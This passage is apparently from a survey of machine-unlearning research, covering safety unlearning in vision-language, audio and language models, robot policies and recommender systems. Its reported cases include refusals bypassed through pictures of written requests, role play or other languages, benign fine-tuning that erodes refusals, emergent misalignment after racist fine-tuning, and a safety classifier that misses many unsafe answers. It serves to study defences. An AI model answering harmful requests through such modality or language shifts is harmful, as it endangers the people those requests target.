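| InstructBLIP | 95.2% | 3.1% | 15.3% | 2.8% |
| IDEFICS | 100% | 31.9% | 31.9% | 9.7% |

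Balaji and colleagues attribute the differences to the layers connecting the image encoder to the language model. In their account, InstructBLIP's narrow channel ties pictures closely to text, so unlearning one affects the other. LLaVA's looser connection lets the language model develop separate ways of handling pictures and text. IDEFICS also ties them closely, but across so many layers that the unlearning is spread thin. This explanation fits the table, but the models also have different image encoders, and three models are too few to establish the cause.

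Another experiment applied the picture unlearning to one part of each model at a time. Changing only the image encoder or only the connecting layer gave no protection against typed requests. This was inevitable for the image encoder, because typed requests never pass through it.

The difference between the two directions is also hard to interpret because each used its own forget set and its own test. Some of the 72 typed requests have legitimate answers, such as one asking what materials a mining company needs for controlled demolition. Because attacks are scored by counting refusal phrases, any helpful reply counts as a successful attack, so part of LLaVA's 40.3% may be acceptable replies.

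### Shallow forgetting and CrossInf

The models that had unlearned harmful text did well on FigStep but refused much less often when shown other pictures of written requests. Balaji and colleagues made 90 new pictures in eleven varieties, such as role play and other languages, and showed them to these models. Between 58% and 69% of the answers contained no refusal phrase, and Llama Guard flagged 16% to 39% as unsafe. FigStep also consists of pictures of writing, so the image format alone doesn't explain the failures.

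The researchers call this shallow unlearning, and the models' internal states support that description. Unlearning mainly changed the last layers and left the early and middle ones almost unchanged. The last layers also control refusals in Guo and colleagues' experiments on chat models. In LLaVA, text unlearning barely altered the internal states for harmful pictures (a similarity of 0.95, where 1 means no change), even though the model had begun to refuse them.

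CrossInf, the remedy that Balaji and colleagues propose, applies the same unlearning loss to only part of the language model. It divides the model into blocks, each a single weight matrix in a single layer, and looks for blocks that matter for both kinds of input. The score of block b is

S_b = sum over i and j of |I_b[i, j]|, where I_b = −G_cross C⁻¹ G_fᵀ

G_f has one row for each forget-set example, and G_cross has one row for each of about 50 examples of the other kind of input. Each row contains two numbers, the sizes of the gradients for LoRA's matrices A and B. The matrix C adjusts for how large the forget set's gradients generally are in that block. CrossInf then unlearns with the highest-scoring 30% or 50% of the blocks, depending on the model, and freezes the rest. It uses the roughly 50 extra examples only for scoring, not for training. The scoring takes less than two minutes.

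The rows record the sizes of gradients but not their directions, so a high score means that both kinds of input would change a block strongly, though not necessarily in the same way. Shared protection would seem to require that they change it in the same way. Unlearning with an equal number of randomly chosen blocks would show how much the scores contribute.

CrossInf almost eliminated unsafe answers, as classified by Llama Guard. After unlearning with pictures, the share of unsafe answers to typed requests fell from 13.9% to 1.4% in LLaVA and to zero in the other two models. On the new pictures, it fell to zero in all three. The results were less favorable when measured by refusal phrases. For typed requests, the share of answers without a refusal was 43.1% in LLaVA, slightly higher than with ordinary unlearning. On the new pictures, with the same share of blocks as in the main experiments,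 it fell from 64.4% to 22.1% in IDEFICS and from 69.2% to 62.5% in LLaVA, but rose from 57.7% to 63.5% in InstructBLIP. Balaji and colleagues report much lower figures for this test (3.8%, 47.1% and 13.5%), but they chose the share of blocks for each model using the same pictures they tested it on.

They explain the disagreement by noting that LLaVA often produces broken text, which contains no refusal but isn't useful to anyone. That is probably part of the reason. But three people labeled a sample of answers and found that Llama Guard had missed 49% of the unsafe ones, and 74% of the unsafe ones written after unlearning. If five of the 72 answers were unsafe and Llama Guard had a 26% chance of catching each one, it would miss all five about 22% of the time. CrossInf probably helps, most clearly in IDEFICS, but a score of zero isn't evidence that the harmful answers are gone.

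### Damage that a text-only test can miss

Similar gaps appear when fine-tuning makes a model less safe. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) trained Gemma3-4B, a small Google model that accepts text and images, on 1,500 photos of faces paired with questions and racist answers. They wanted to see whether this narrow, harmful fine-tuning would also make the model behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment.

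The tests were 150 typed prompts on general topics and 250 questions about everyday photos. The model answered each one three times, another AI model rated the severity of misalignment in each answer from 0 (harmless) to 100 (severe), and the researchers kept the worst score. The original model scored 1.37 on the image questions. After LoRA training at rank 128, the average score was 70.71 with images and 41.19 with text alone. At rank 8, which trains far fewer weights, the scores were 39.12 with images and only 1.19 with text, so a provider who tested that model only with typed prompts would have found almost nothing wrong.

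A defense tested only on typed prompts can look successful even if the model has become much worse with pictures. Gulati and Raval didn't test a defense that acts before or during fine-tuning, so their results can't show that such defenses protect text better than images. They tried two repairs after fine-tuning. One was another round of fine-tuning on harmless answers, and the other was steering, which shifts the model's internal activations away from the misaligned behavior while it runs. Both substantially lowered the scores, fine-tuning more than steering, but neither removed the misalignment completely.

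The results also don't show that safety is generally weaker for images. The harmful training examples all contained pictures, so the image questions resembled them more than the typed prompts did. The two tests also used different questions. A fairer comparison would use the same questions with and without a picture, and include a second model trained on racist text alone.

Gulati and Raval report that the score was already 39.12, with a margin of error of 1.51, when only 10% of the training data was harmful. They give exactly the same figures for rank 8 with entirely harmful data, so one of the two may be a copying error.

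### When a harmless recording resembles a harmful one

Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusal of spoken requests when every recording in the training data is harmless. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) asked which harmless recordings weaken refusals the most. A recording can resemble a harmful request in content or in sound. For example, a question about how locksmiths open a jammed door is close in content to a request for help with a burglary. A cake recipe may be close to that request in sound if the voice and tone are similar.

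To measure closeness, the team used encoders that turn each recording into a list of numbers e, and calculated

d = 1 − (e_benign · e_harmful) / (‖e_benign‖ ‖e_harmful‖)

The distance d is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. For each harmless recording, the researchers found the distance to the nearest harmful one, then fine-tuned on the harmless recordings with the smallest distances. They did this with each of three encoders. One worked only from a transcript and so captured content, another mainly captured voice and delivery, and the third captured both.

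The table shows how often three audio models gave harmful answers to harmful spoken requests. Each fine-tuning run used a quarter of the same collection of spoken questions.

| Model | Before | Random quarter | Closest in content | Closest in sound | Closest in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 4.6% | 5.4% | 87.1% | 34.6% | 33.1% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.7% | 13.9% | 20.2% | 2.9% | 21.4% |
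| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.2% | 5.2% | 9.4% | 23.5% | 30.1% |

Roh and colleagues attribute the differences to what each model passes to its language model. Qwen2.5-Omni passes on the encoder's output almost unchanged, so details of the voice survive and can affect safety. Audio Flamingo 3 loses many of these details in a connecting layer that compresses the output. Kimi-Audio converts part of the sound into units that preserve the content better than the voice.

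The explanation is reasonable, but the numbers are unstable. With randomly chosen recordings, Kimi-Audio's rate was 5.4% after training on a quarter of the collection, 2.9% after half and 32.7% after three quarters. The 87.1% rate dropped to 27.5% when the researchers used the closest half instead of the closest quarter. On a second set of harmful requests, the model trained on the closest quarter had a rate of 26.3%, compared with 14.2% before fine-tuning. All the harmful requests came from a single speech synthesizer, so "close in sound" may partly mean that a recording sounds like that synthesizer.

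Training on text wasn't consistently safer than training on speech. Training Audio Flamingo 3 on the recordings closest in content raised its rate to 20.2%, while training it on transcripts of those recordings instead lowered the rate to 2.1%. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the transcripts did more damage than the recordings (16.4% versus 9.4%). A provider therefore can't assume that a fine-tuning defense tested on text will face the same amount of damage when customers upload speech.

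The audio encoders stayed frozen, so the damage must have arisen in the language model, where the internal signal associated with refusal weakened in the late layers. Roh and colleagues believe that text models fail differently, with fine-tuning overwriting both the recognition of harm and the refusal. But Cao and colleagues could still detect harmful requests in fine-tuned chat models using probes, so speech and text may well fail in the same way. The evidence for Qwen2.5-Omni is thin because Roh and colleagues found its refusal signal by comparing 519 requests that it refused with only one that it answered.

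Two defenses follow from these results. One is to fine-tune on the recordings farthest from harmful ones. This left Audio Flamingo 3 safer than before fine-tuning in every test, but it didn't protect Qwen2.5-Omni, whose rate rose from 0.2% to between 1.7% and 10.8%. The other is for the provider to start every conversation with a written instruction to refuse harmful requests. This brought the rate close to zero in the worst-affected version of each model. Like Guo and colleagues' fixed refusal phrase, the instruction works without changing the weights, but anyone who runs a copy of the model can leave it out.

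### Forgetting in one language

Languages are a simpler case because a question in Turkish passes through the same parts of a model as one in English, but unlearning a fact in one language often leaves it available in another. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) taught the language model Qwen2.5-7B facts about 200 invented authors in one language. They then made it unlearn two of them, in the same language or a different one, by training it to prefer "I don't know" to the correct answer.

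The next table shows how well the model answered questions about those two authors in the language in which it had learned the facts. Scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how well the answers match the facts. The last five columns give the change in score after unlearning in each language, so a large negative number means the model forgot.

| Taught and asked in | Score before | English | German | Russian | Turkish | Chinese |
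|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | −90 | −17 | −13 | −16 | −7 |
| German | 90 | −41 | −86 | −10 | −8 | −3 |
| Russian | 95 | −10 | −11 | −90 | −3 | −6 |
| Turkish | 99 | −55 | −29 | −16 | −95 | −17 |
| Chinese | 82 | 0 | +2 | +2 | +6 | −77 |

Unlearning worked well in the language used for it and usually much less well elsewhere. English had the most effect on other languages, particularly Turkish and German, but unlearning in those two had little effect on English. Xiang and colleagues think that a shared alphabet and a shared language family both help, and that English is influential because it dominates the pretraining data. (Translated captions also made a difference in the SPQR tests of image generators.)

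The Turkish result is surprising because the model taught in Turkish had scored only 11 when asked in English, yet unlearning the facts in English removed more than half of its ability to give them in Turkish. A second experiment suggests why. The model taught in English also scored 11 when asked in German, but its score rose by 61 points when the researchers told it to answer the German questions in English. It could process the questions and retrieve the facts, but couldn't express them in German. An evaluator who gets no harmful answer in one language therefore can't conclude that the model lacks the knowledge.

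Unlearning also had not removed the facts completely. Shifting the unlearned model's internal activations in a single direction, with no further training, recovered about half of the forgotten knowledge in Qwen2.5-7B and 90% in Gemma2-9B. These are upper estimates, because the researchers used the forgotten questions to choose the strength of the shift. But they fit the other evidence that unlearning mostly suppresses answers in the last layers.

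### Forgetting tigers in sketches but not in photos

When an image classifier is made to forget an object in one style, the forgetting can spread too far into other styles. Ahmed, Ahsan and Zaheer (2026), in *Cross-Domain Generalization in Machine Unlearning via Label-Conditioned Energy Magnitude Regularization*, trained a classifier on 26 kinds of object in photos, sketches, clip art and paintings. They then made it forget tigers, using only the tiger sketches as the forget set. Afterwards, the classifier misidentified 96.1% of tiger sketches, but also 83.7% of tigers in the other three styles. For lions and scissors, the error in the other styles was above 98%.

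If the goal is to remove data, this spread is a failure. A model retrained without the tiger sketches still recognized about 80% of them, because it had learned what tigers look like from the photos and paintings, and it misidentified only 3.3% of tigers in those other styles. Ahmed and colleagues take the opposite view, that retraining failed to delete the tigers, which makes sense only if the goal is to remove the whole behavior. The spread also hurt accuracy on everything the model should have kept, which fell from 96.0% to 76.7%. Accuracy fell most on lions, the animals in the collection most similar to tigers.

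The method deliberately spreads forgetting to similar pictures, which partly explains this. But plain reverse training on the sketches, which doesn't do that, made the classifier misidentify every tiger in every style. The styles share so many internal features that it is difficult to damage one without the rest.

Developers sometimes want a model to stop recognizing objects in one style of image but keep recognizing them in others. For example, a self-driving car should recognize a real car on the road but not react to one drawn on a billboard. In *Approximate Domain Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, Kawamura, Goto and colleagues (2025) tried to make CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, forget one style and keep the others. They first used two losses that are standard for making a model forget a class. One trains the model to label the pictures to keep correctly, and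 the other trains it to spread its guesses evenly across labels for the pictures to forget. On a collection of household and office objects in four styles, the model still recognized about 60% of pictures in the style it was supposed to forget.

The cause seems to be the same sharing of features, but here it preserved recognition in the forgotten style. CLIP represents a photo of a mug and a drawing of a mug so similarly that a simple classifier using its features could name the style only 26% of the time, about the same as guessing. Kawamura and colleagues therefore added a loss that pushes the styles apart inside the model, and a component that adapts to each picture. The classifier could then name the style 79% of the time. Recognition accuracy in the forgotten style fell to about 36%. In the other styles it was 78%, compared with 80% for the standard losses.

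In a larger test with just photos and sketches, models trained with the standard losses already made errors on 96% of pictures in the forgotten style. The new method mainly improved accuracy on the style to be kept, from 61% to 64%. The difficulty of separating styles evidently depends on the collection of pictures. The method also requires a style label for each training picture, although the researchers report that estimated labels can fill some gaps.

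### Robots

A robot's unwanted behavior can come from how it sees, how it connects what it sees with an instruction, or how it tends to move. OpenVLA, for example, has an image encoder, a connecting layer and a language model whose output represents seven numbers that control a robot arm. If the robot reaches for a red cup when told to pick up a blue one, the encoder may represent the colors poorly, the connecting layer may link the red cup to the word "blue", or the language model may have learned to grab whichever cup is closest.

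Ranjan and Polyzou (2026), in *VLA-Forget*, argue that an unlearning method should therefore edit all three parts. Correcting the robot's vision could leave the habit of reaching, and correcting the habit could leave the wrong link between picture and word. Their method works through the parts in turn. In the image encoder and connecting layer, it gives each layer the score

φ = (‖g_f‖ / ‖θ‖) · (1 − cos(g_f, g_r))^α

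where g_f and g_r are the layer's gradients for the forget and retain sets, θ is its weights and α is a constant. The score is high when the forget set would change the layer a lot and in a different direction from the retain set. If the two gradients point the same way, the cosine is 1 and the score is 0. In the language model, VLA-Forget uses a simpler ratio, ‖g_f‖ / ‖g_r‖, and adds layers one at a time until the robot has forgotten enough. It trains with LoRA and, like SafeGrad, removes the parts of gradients that conflict.

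The main test used recorded demonstrations from real robots. The last column shows safety violations after quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model can run on a smaller computer.

| Method | Task success | Safety violations | Violations after 4-bit quantization |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 68% | 17% | 23% |
| SalUn | 71% | 12% | 10% |
| Gradient ascent | 40% | 5% | 16% |
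| NPO | 74% | 8% | 13% |
| VLA-Forget | 78% | 5% | 8% |

VLA-Forget had the best combination of task success and safety, but the older methods worked better on robots than the argument for a specialized method might suggest. NPO, which was developed for language models, was only four points worse on task success and three points worse on violations, and results typically varied by one to three points between runs. Gradient ascent, which trains a model in reverse and tends to ruin chat models, also ruined the robot's other skills. The comparison doesn't include the unedited robot, so it shows which method left the fewest violations but not how many each method removed.

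The case for editing all three parts is also weaker than it looks. Editing only the language model gave 74% task success and 8% violations. Also editing the connecting layer improved these to 77% and 6%. Editing the image encoder too gave 78% and 5%, a further change small enough to be chance. When Ranjan and Polyzou edited the image encoder and language model but not the connecting layer, task success fell to 70%. They say they included vision mainly to make the robot rely less on particular visual triggers, not to raise task success.

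Quantization rounds a model's weights, so quantizing a model after unlearning counts as a later update. It raised VLA-Forget's violations by only three points. Violations more than tripled with gradient ascent but fell slightly with SalUn, which is hard to explain. Rounding is a much milder change than further training, so these figures are little help to someone who plans to fine-tune the robot for a new job.

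Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models*, select internal features to suppress instead of layers to edit. Their method, SOUL, targets an error in which a robot acts as if it has done something it hasn't. For instance, it closes its gripper without grasping an object, then moves across the table and goes through the motions of putting the object down.

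SOUL uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. It then compares how strongly each feature activates in three kinds of attempt:

s = m_hallucination − ½ (m_success + m_other failure)

Each m is a feature's peak activation, averaged over attempts of that kind. If the averages are 0.9 for failures with the hallucination, 0.1 for successes and 0.3 for other failures, the score is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. Including the other failures helps avoid picking features that are active whenever anything goes wrong. SOUL fine-tunes the robot's model to weaken the features most specific to the hallucination and strengthen those associated with success.

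Across two robot models, two simulated environments and a real robot arm, the hallucination rate fell by an average of 21.7 percentage points, and the task success rate rose by 22.1 points. The robots kept 89% of the behaviors that had worked before. SOUL needs recordings of the robot succeeding and failing, but not the original training data, so it is practical for a company that has only the finished model. However, SOUL corrects a malfunction, and a robot without that malfunction may still obey a dangerous instruction.

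## Do general unlearning methods work in recommender systems?

General unlearning methods work in some recommender systems and badly damage others. The result can depend on the dataset, the model and how many people's data is deleted at once. In one benchmark, a method from a competition on face photos ruined an online shop's recommendations. Another entry from the same competition sometimes did better than a method made for recommenders.

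Recommenders are good for testing data removal because most are small enough to retrain from scratch, so researchers can compare an unlearned model with a retrained one. They can rarely do this for chat models or image generators.

### Why a deleted click may change nothing

Most recommenders use collaborative filtering, which predicts what a person will like based on what people with similar records chose. In this small example, a tick marks a film that someone has watched.

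| | Alien | Blade Runner | Dune | Casablanca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Ben | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Chloe | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Dev | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| Eve | | | | ✓ |

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe have watched *Alien*, *Blade Runner* and *Dune*, and Dev has watched only the first two. The system recommends *Dune* to Dev because everyone else who watched those two films also watched it. If Ana deletes her whole record, Ben's and Chloe's records still show the same pattern, so Dev still gets *Dune*. If she deletes only her *Dune* viewing, her record matches Dev's, and the system recommends *Dune* to her too. A model retrained without the deleted data would make the same recommendations, so neither result means that unlearning failed.

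Real systems rarely compare records directly. A common design, matrix factorization, gives each user u a list of numbers p_u and each item i a list q_i. These lists are called embeddings, and the predicted interest is their dot product:

score(u, i) = p_u · q_i

Training adjusts both lists for every click, so Ana's click on *Dune* changes the film's embedding and affects its score for everyone else. Deleting her data carelessly could therefore worsen other users' recommendations. *Customized Retrieval-Augmented Generation with LLM for Debiasing Recommendation Unlearning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a Harry Potter fan whose departure leaves other Harry Potter fans with worse recommendations.

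### SISA and RecEraser: retraining only part of the system

*Machine Unlearning* (2019) introduced SISA, a general method for exact unlearning. The developer splits the training data into separate parts, called shards, trains one model on each, and combines the models' answers. The models exchange nothing during training, so deleting an example only requires retraining the model whose shard contained it. The developer also feeds each shard to its model in slices and saves a copy of the model before adding each slice. Retraining can then restart from the last copy trained without the deleted example.

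The savings shrink as deletions accumulate. With ten equal shards and 100 randomly chosen deletions, the chance that a given shard has no deletions is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%, so all ten models almost certainly need retraining.

SISA can be used with any kind of model, but it suits an image classifier better than a recommender. A model can still learn what cats look like from a random tenth of a large photo collection, but splitting a shop's customers into random tenths cuts most of the links between similar customers. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) explain in *Selective and Collaborative Influence Function for Efficient Recommendation Unlearning* that if two users share an item but land in different shards, each shard's model learns its own embedding of that item, and combining the models later doesn't restore the link. For example, if Dev shared a shard only with Eve, nothing in that shard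 would connect *Alien* with *Dune*.

*A Survey on Recommendation Unlearning* (2024) describes two changes that RecEraser makes to adapt SISA to recommenders. It puts similar users or items in the same shard, so Dev would probably join Ana, Ben and Chloe. It also trains a small network that sets how much weight each shard's model gets. *Recommendation Unlearning via Matrix Correction* (2023) points out that each deletion then requires retraining this network as well as the affected model. The grouping also depends on data that users may later delete, so a developer who keeps the old groups doesn't get exactly the same result as retraining from scratch.

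Zhang and colleagues compared these methods after deleting a random 10% of users' ratings. The table shows the hit rate at 10, which is how often an item the user chose appears in the top ten recommendations. BPR is a form of matrix factorization. LightGCN also passes information along the links between users and items. SCIF, in the last row, avoids retraining.

| Method | MovieLens-100K, BPR | MovieLens-100K, LightGCN | Netflix, BPR | Netflix, LightGCN |
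|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0.785 | 0.774 | 0.904 | 0.888 |
| SISA | 0.424 | 0.390 | 0.220 | 0.264 |
| RecEraser | 0.458 | 0.614 | 0.667 | 0.713 |
| SCIF | 0.409 | 0.610 | 0.401 | 0.476 |

With SISA, the hit rate fell by almost half on MovieLens-100K, a small collection of film ratings, and by about three quarters on Netflix ratings. RecEraser recovered much of the loss on Netflix but very little on MovieLens with BPR. It was also slow, taking 404 seconds to delete one user from the Netflix BPR model, compared with 116 for SISA and 527 for full retraining.

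The team that reported these figures developed a rival method, CRAGRU, and the figures may favor it. CRAGRU's hit rate on MovieLens-100K with BPR was 0.712, but the method doesn't remove data from the recommender. The unchanged model produces a shortlist, and a language model then chooses from it using the user's history without the deleted entries. The deleted data can still influence the shortlist, so CRAGRU is closer to an output filter than to unlearning.

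### SCIF: calculating the change instead of retraining

SCIF estimates how the weights would have turned out without the deleted data and moves them there in one step. It builds on influence functions, a statistical tool for measuring how much one example affects a trained model. Suppose the weights θ* minimize the total loss, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's curvature. Deleting an example z then moves the minimum to approximately

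θ_new = θ* + H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ*)

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the example's loss. Imagine a model with a single weight that predicts Ana's typical rating. She has given ratings of 4, 4 and 1, and the loss for each is ½(θ − rating)². Training gives θ* = 3, and H = 3. To delete the 1, the formula adds (3 − 1)/3 and gives 3.67. Retraining would give 4. The estimate falls short because H still counts the deleted rating, an error that would hardly matter with a million ratings.

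Li and colleagues made two changes for recommenders. When they retrained models without certain users, mainly those users' own embeddings changed, so SCIF updates only these and has a much smaller H to deal with. The other change responds to a problem that *Making Recommender Systems Forget* (2022) also describes, which is that reversing one person's data ignores its effect on linked data. SCIF replaces the deleted rating with a stand-in z̄, normally the user's average rating:

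θ_new = θ* + H⁻¹ [∇ℓ(z, θ*) − ∇ℓ(z̄, θ*)]

Ana's remaining ratings average 4, so the new estimate is 3 + (2 + 1)/3 = 4, exactly the retrained answer.

The formula fits real recommenders less well because it assumes a bowl-shaped loss and a model that has reached its minimum, and neural networks usually meet neither condition. Zhang and colleagues also object on privacy grounds that SCIF never truly deletes a record, because it only replaces the rating with an average. The model may still contain a trace of the fact that Ana rated the film. If only her embedding changes, her effect on the film's embedding also remains.

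SCIF came close to retraining in its inventors' tests. After they deleted 5% of users from a LightGCN model trained on a larger MovieLens collection, the hit rate at 10 was 0.553 with SCIF, 0.595 with retraining and 0.381 with RecEraser. They also trained a classifier to tell from the embeddings whether a user had been in the training data. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the classifier's accuracy was 74% on the original model, 56% after SCIF and 54% after retraining.

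RecEraser did much better than SCIF in Zhang and colleagues' Netflix tests, so the ranking depends on the data or on who runs the experiment. IFRU, a fuller version of the influence calculation, has an equally mixed record. *Obliviate* (2026) reports that it stays close to retraining but uses a lot of memory, while in Zhang and colleagues' tests its hit rate on Netflix with BPR was only 0.202.

### Three methods from a competition on face photos

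In 2023, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS hosted an unlearning competition that drew 1,121 teams. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes the task, in which a model guesses people's ages from photos of their faces and some of those people ask for their data to be deleted. Entries had to finish in about a fifth of the time retraining would take.

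To measure data removal, the organizers produced hundreds of unlearned models and hundreds of retrained ones, then checked how easily simple rules could tell the two groups apart by their confidence on each deleted photo. They used the rules' error rates to estimate ε, which limits how far unlearning may differ from retraining. They then lowered the score of any method that made the model less accurate.

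Most of the leading entries first damaged the model to erase the deleted photos, then repaired it with the remaining ones. Three of them later appeared in tests on recommenders:

- **Fanchuan** trains the model to spread its guesses evenly over all possible answers for the deleted examples. It then alternates between pushing the internal representations of deleted examples away from those of retained ones and ordinary training on the retained data.
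- **Kookmin** resets some of the weights to fresh starting values and trains on retained data, with smaller steps for the weights it didn't reset. It picks the weights whose gradients on the forget set and the retain set are most alike.
- **Seif** adds random noise to the weights and then trains on retained data.

None of these steps requires images, so all three methods can run on a recommender. But in a follow-up to the competition, Triantafillou and colleagues applied the leading entries to a collection of handwritten characters, with little or no new tuning, and only some still beat older methods. Sebastian, which did best without any tuning, isn't one of these three. A method that needs new settings for a different set of images will probably need them for shopping data too.

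### ERASE: small requests, one after another

Earlier tests of unlearning in recommenders were unrealistic. The benchmark *CURE4Rec* (2024) covered only collaborative filtering and deleted 5% or more of the data at once. In *Towards a Real-World Aligned Benchmark for Unlearning in Recommender Systems* (2025), Lubitzsch, Ovcharenko and colleagues point out that 5% would mean 650,000 people at Bol, an online shop with more than 13 million users. Real requests arrive a few at a time. Companies the team interviewed for its full benchmark, ERASE, said they currently act on deletion requests only when they retrain, every week or month.

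ERASE covers three tasks: collaborative filtering, predicting the next click in a visit to a website, and predicting a customer's next shopping basket. It uses nine datasets and nine models. The seven unlearning methods are SCIF, the three competition entries, and GIF, CEU and IDEA, which use similar curvature-based updates and were made for models that work on networks of linked items. The researchers left out RecEraser and similar methods because their running time grows with the whole training set. They ran each experiment five times, in one of two scenarios:

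- **Sensitive items.** Users ask, one after another, to delete purchases from a sensitive category, such as alcohol for someone with an addiction. The score is the share of these users who still see such an item among their top 20 recommendations.
- **Spam.** Fake users have clicked on products they want to promote, adding fake clicks equal to 1% of the training data. The developer removes 256 fake users at a time. The score is nDCG@20, which measures how well the top 20 recommendations match what real users choose, with more credit for matches near the top.

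The table shows a spam experiment on RSC15, a dataset of online shopping clicks, and a sensitive-item experiment on Instacart, a dataset of grocery orders. Each experiment uses the model that gave the best recommendations on its dataset. Ranking quality is nDCG@20 as a percentage.

| Method | RSC15: ranking quality | Instacart: users still shown sensitive items | Instacart: ranking quality |
|---|---|---|---|
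| Retraining | 42.27 | 37% | 30.38 |
| SCIF | 42.27 | 82% | 28.55 |
| Fanchuan | 32.76 | 74% | 20.27 |
| Kookmin | 33.94 | 75% | 19.96 |
| Seif | 0.04 | 60% | 0.24 |

On RSC15, SCIF matched retraining, while Seif cut the model's ranking quality by 99.9%. On Instacart, however, Seif left fewer users with sensitive recommendations than SCIF did. Both results need closer examination.

### Does unlearning repair a model after spam?

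On RSC15, spam had lowered one model's ranking quality from 42.27 to 41.41, and SCIF restored it to 42.27. SCIF also came within 0.04 points of retraining on the other three models tested on this dataset. Each unlearning request took a minute or two, while retraining took 6 to 24 hours.

The spam had reduced ranking quality by only 2%. Fanchuan and Kookmin each reduced it by about 20%, so a shop that used either one would have been better off keeping the spam. Lubitzsch and colleagues suspect that Kookmin's resets hurt popular products, because spammers mix clicks on popular items with clicks on the ones they are promoting. Confining the damage to the promoted items might help, but the researchers warn that a dishonest seller could then use unlearning to harm a competitor's product.

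SCIF's results were much weaker on NowP, a collection of social media posts about songs. The official score for the best model there is −4.6%, meaning its ranking quality was 4.6% below that of the retrained model. But the poisoned model already scored 76.97. SCIF raised that to 77.58, compared with 81.35 after retraining, so it repaired only about a seventh of the damage. On the other three models, it repaired between 4% and 22%. SCIF was also slow. With one model, each request took 215 minutes, so five requests would take longer than the 906 minutes needed for retraining.

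An unlearning method can also score well for reasons unrelated to spam. On Dunnhumby, a dataset of retail purchases, Fanchuan's ranking quality was nearly 10% higher than the retrained model's. But the poisoned model also scored higher than the retrained one (10.07 against 9.58), so the spam had done no measurable damage to repair.

ERASE measures spam removal only by overall ranking quality, not by how often the promoted products still appear, which is what the spammer cares about. A model could recommend well in general and still recommend the spammer's products too often. SCIF's result on RSC15 is good evidence of recovery, but a count of how often those products appear would be better.

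### Why sensitive recommendations remain

On Instacart, even the retrained model showed sensitive items to 37% of the users who had asked to delete them. The same thing happens to Ana, who deletes her record of *Dune* and gets it recommended again because her remaining data still resemble those of people who chose it. A person who wants to stop seeing wine therefore needs behavior removal, and a simple filter on the product category would achieve that better than perfect data removal.

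Every method in the table left more users with sensitive items than retraining did. The appendix gives no figure for the original model, so it's unclear whether SCIF's 82% was an improvement.

Seif came closest to retraining only because it had broken the recommender. Its ranking quality was 0.24, compared with 0.18 for choosing products at random. Its results also varied widely between runs. On average, 60% of users saw a sensitive item, with a reported spread of 54.5 points, which fits three runs in which nearly everyone saw one and two in which nearly nobody did. Some of the other best forgetting scores also came from broken recommenders. On Books, a set of Amazon book reviews, IDEA showed sensitive items to fewer users than retraining did, but its ranking quality was zero. On Food, a set of Amazon food reviews, GIF also showed sensitive items to fewer users than retraining did, but its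 ranking quality was 0.13, compared with 1.08 for retraining.

Kookmin had some successes. On Instacart with a different model, Sets2Sets, the model showed sensitive items to 35% of users after Kookmin, compared with 59% after SCIF and 63% after retraining, and its ranking quality was higher than with either. But in their earlier pilot with the same model and dataset, Lubitzsch and colleagues found that a modified SCIF clearly beat the general methods. The results may differ partly because Sets2Sets is unstable on Instacart, where the retrained model's ranking quality averaged 15.8 with a spread of 8.1.

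On MovieLens with BPR, Kookmin also did slightly better than SCIF on both forgetting and ranking quality. With the other two collaborative-filtering models, both methods gave better recommendations than retraining. The researchers suggest that retraining ran out of time under their one-day limit. This is plausible for MovieLens, where retraining those models took about 23 hours, but it can't be the reason on Food, where retraining took only four to six hours and still produced a worse model. Matching the retrained model is too easy a test in these cases.

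Lubitzsch and colleagues call SCIF the most consistent of the seven methods, but in the sensitive-item scenario they base this on forgetting scores, which don't measure damage to the recommendations. On Books, SCIF reduced the ranking quality of all four models by between 68% and 96%. Recommending the most popular books would have worked better than even the best of these models.

### How much depends on the settings

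Lubitzsch and colleagues tuned the methods on RSC15 and Food, or took over the best settings from earlier work. SCIF's best result therefore comes from a dataset used for tuning. One choice made there mattered a great deal. On part of RSC15, the researchers varied the number of spam users removed at a time and measured how many of the right items the model still found:

| Spam users removed at a time | SCIF | Kookmin | Fanchuan | Seif |
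|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6% | 47.2% | 42.7% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 55.5% | 54.3% | 30.3% | 0.2% |
| 256 | 57.8% | 57.5% | 52.9% | not shown |

SCIF failed almost completely when it removed one user at a time. That may help explain its failure on Books, where requests also came from one user at a time, but it can't be the whole explanation, because SCIF kept nearly all the ranking quality in the same scenario on 30music, a dataset of music streams. A shop can wait until it has a batch of spammers to remove, but it has less reason to delay a request from a customer with an addiction until 255 other users also need to be removed.

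The competition methods needed different settings from those that had worked on faces. Kookmin originally reset 30% of the weights, which made sense for a single large deletion followed by a long repair. ERASE found that resets this large ruined the model after a few requests, so it reduced the share to 0.01%.

They kept Seif's noise at its original standard deviation of 0.6, which is 30 times the 0.02 that the pilot used for most of Kookmin's fresh starting values. The noise also accumulates with each request, so if the repair step did nothing, 100 requests would leave noise with a standard deviation of 0.6 × √100 = 6. Seif's collapse shows that a method's settings don't always work in a new domain. It doesn't show that adding noise is a bad idea for recommenders, since a tenth or a hundredth of the noise might have worked.

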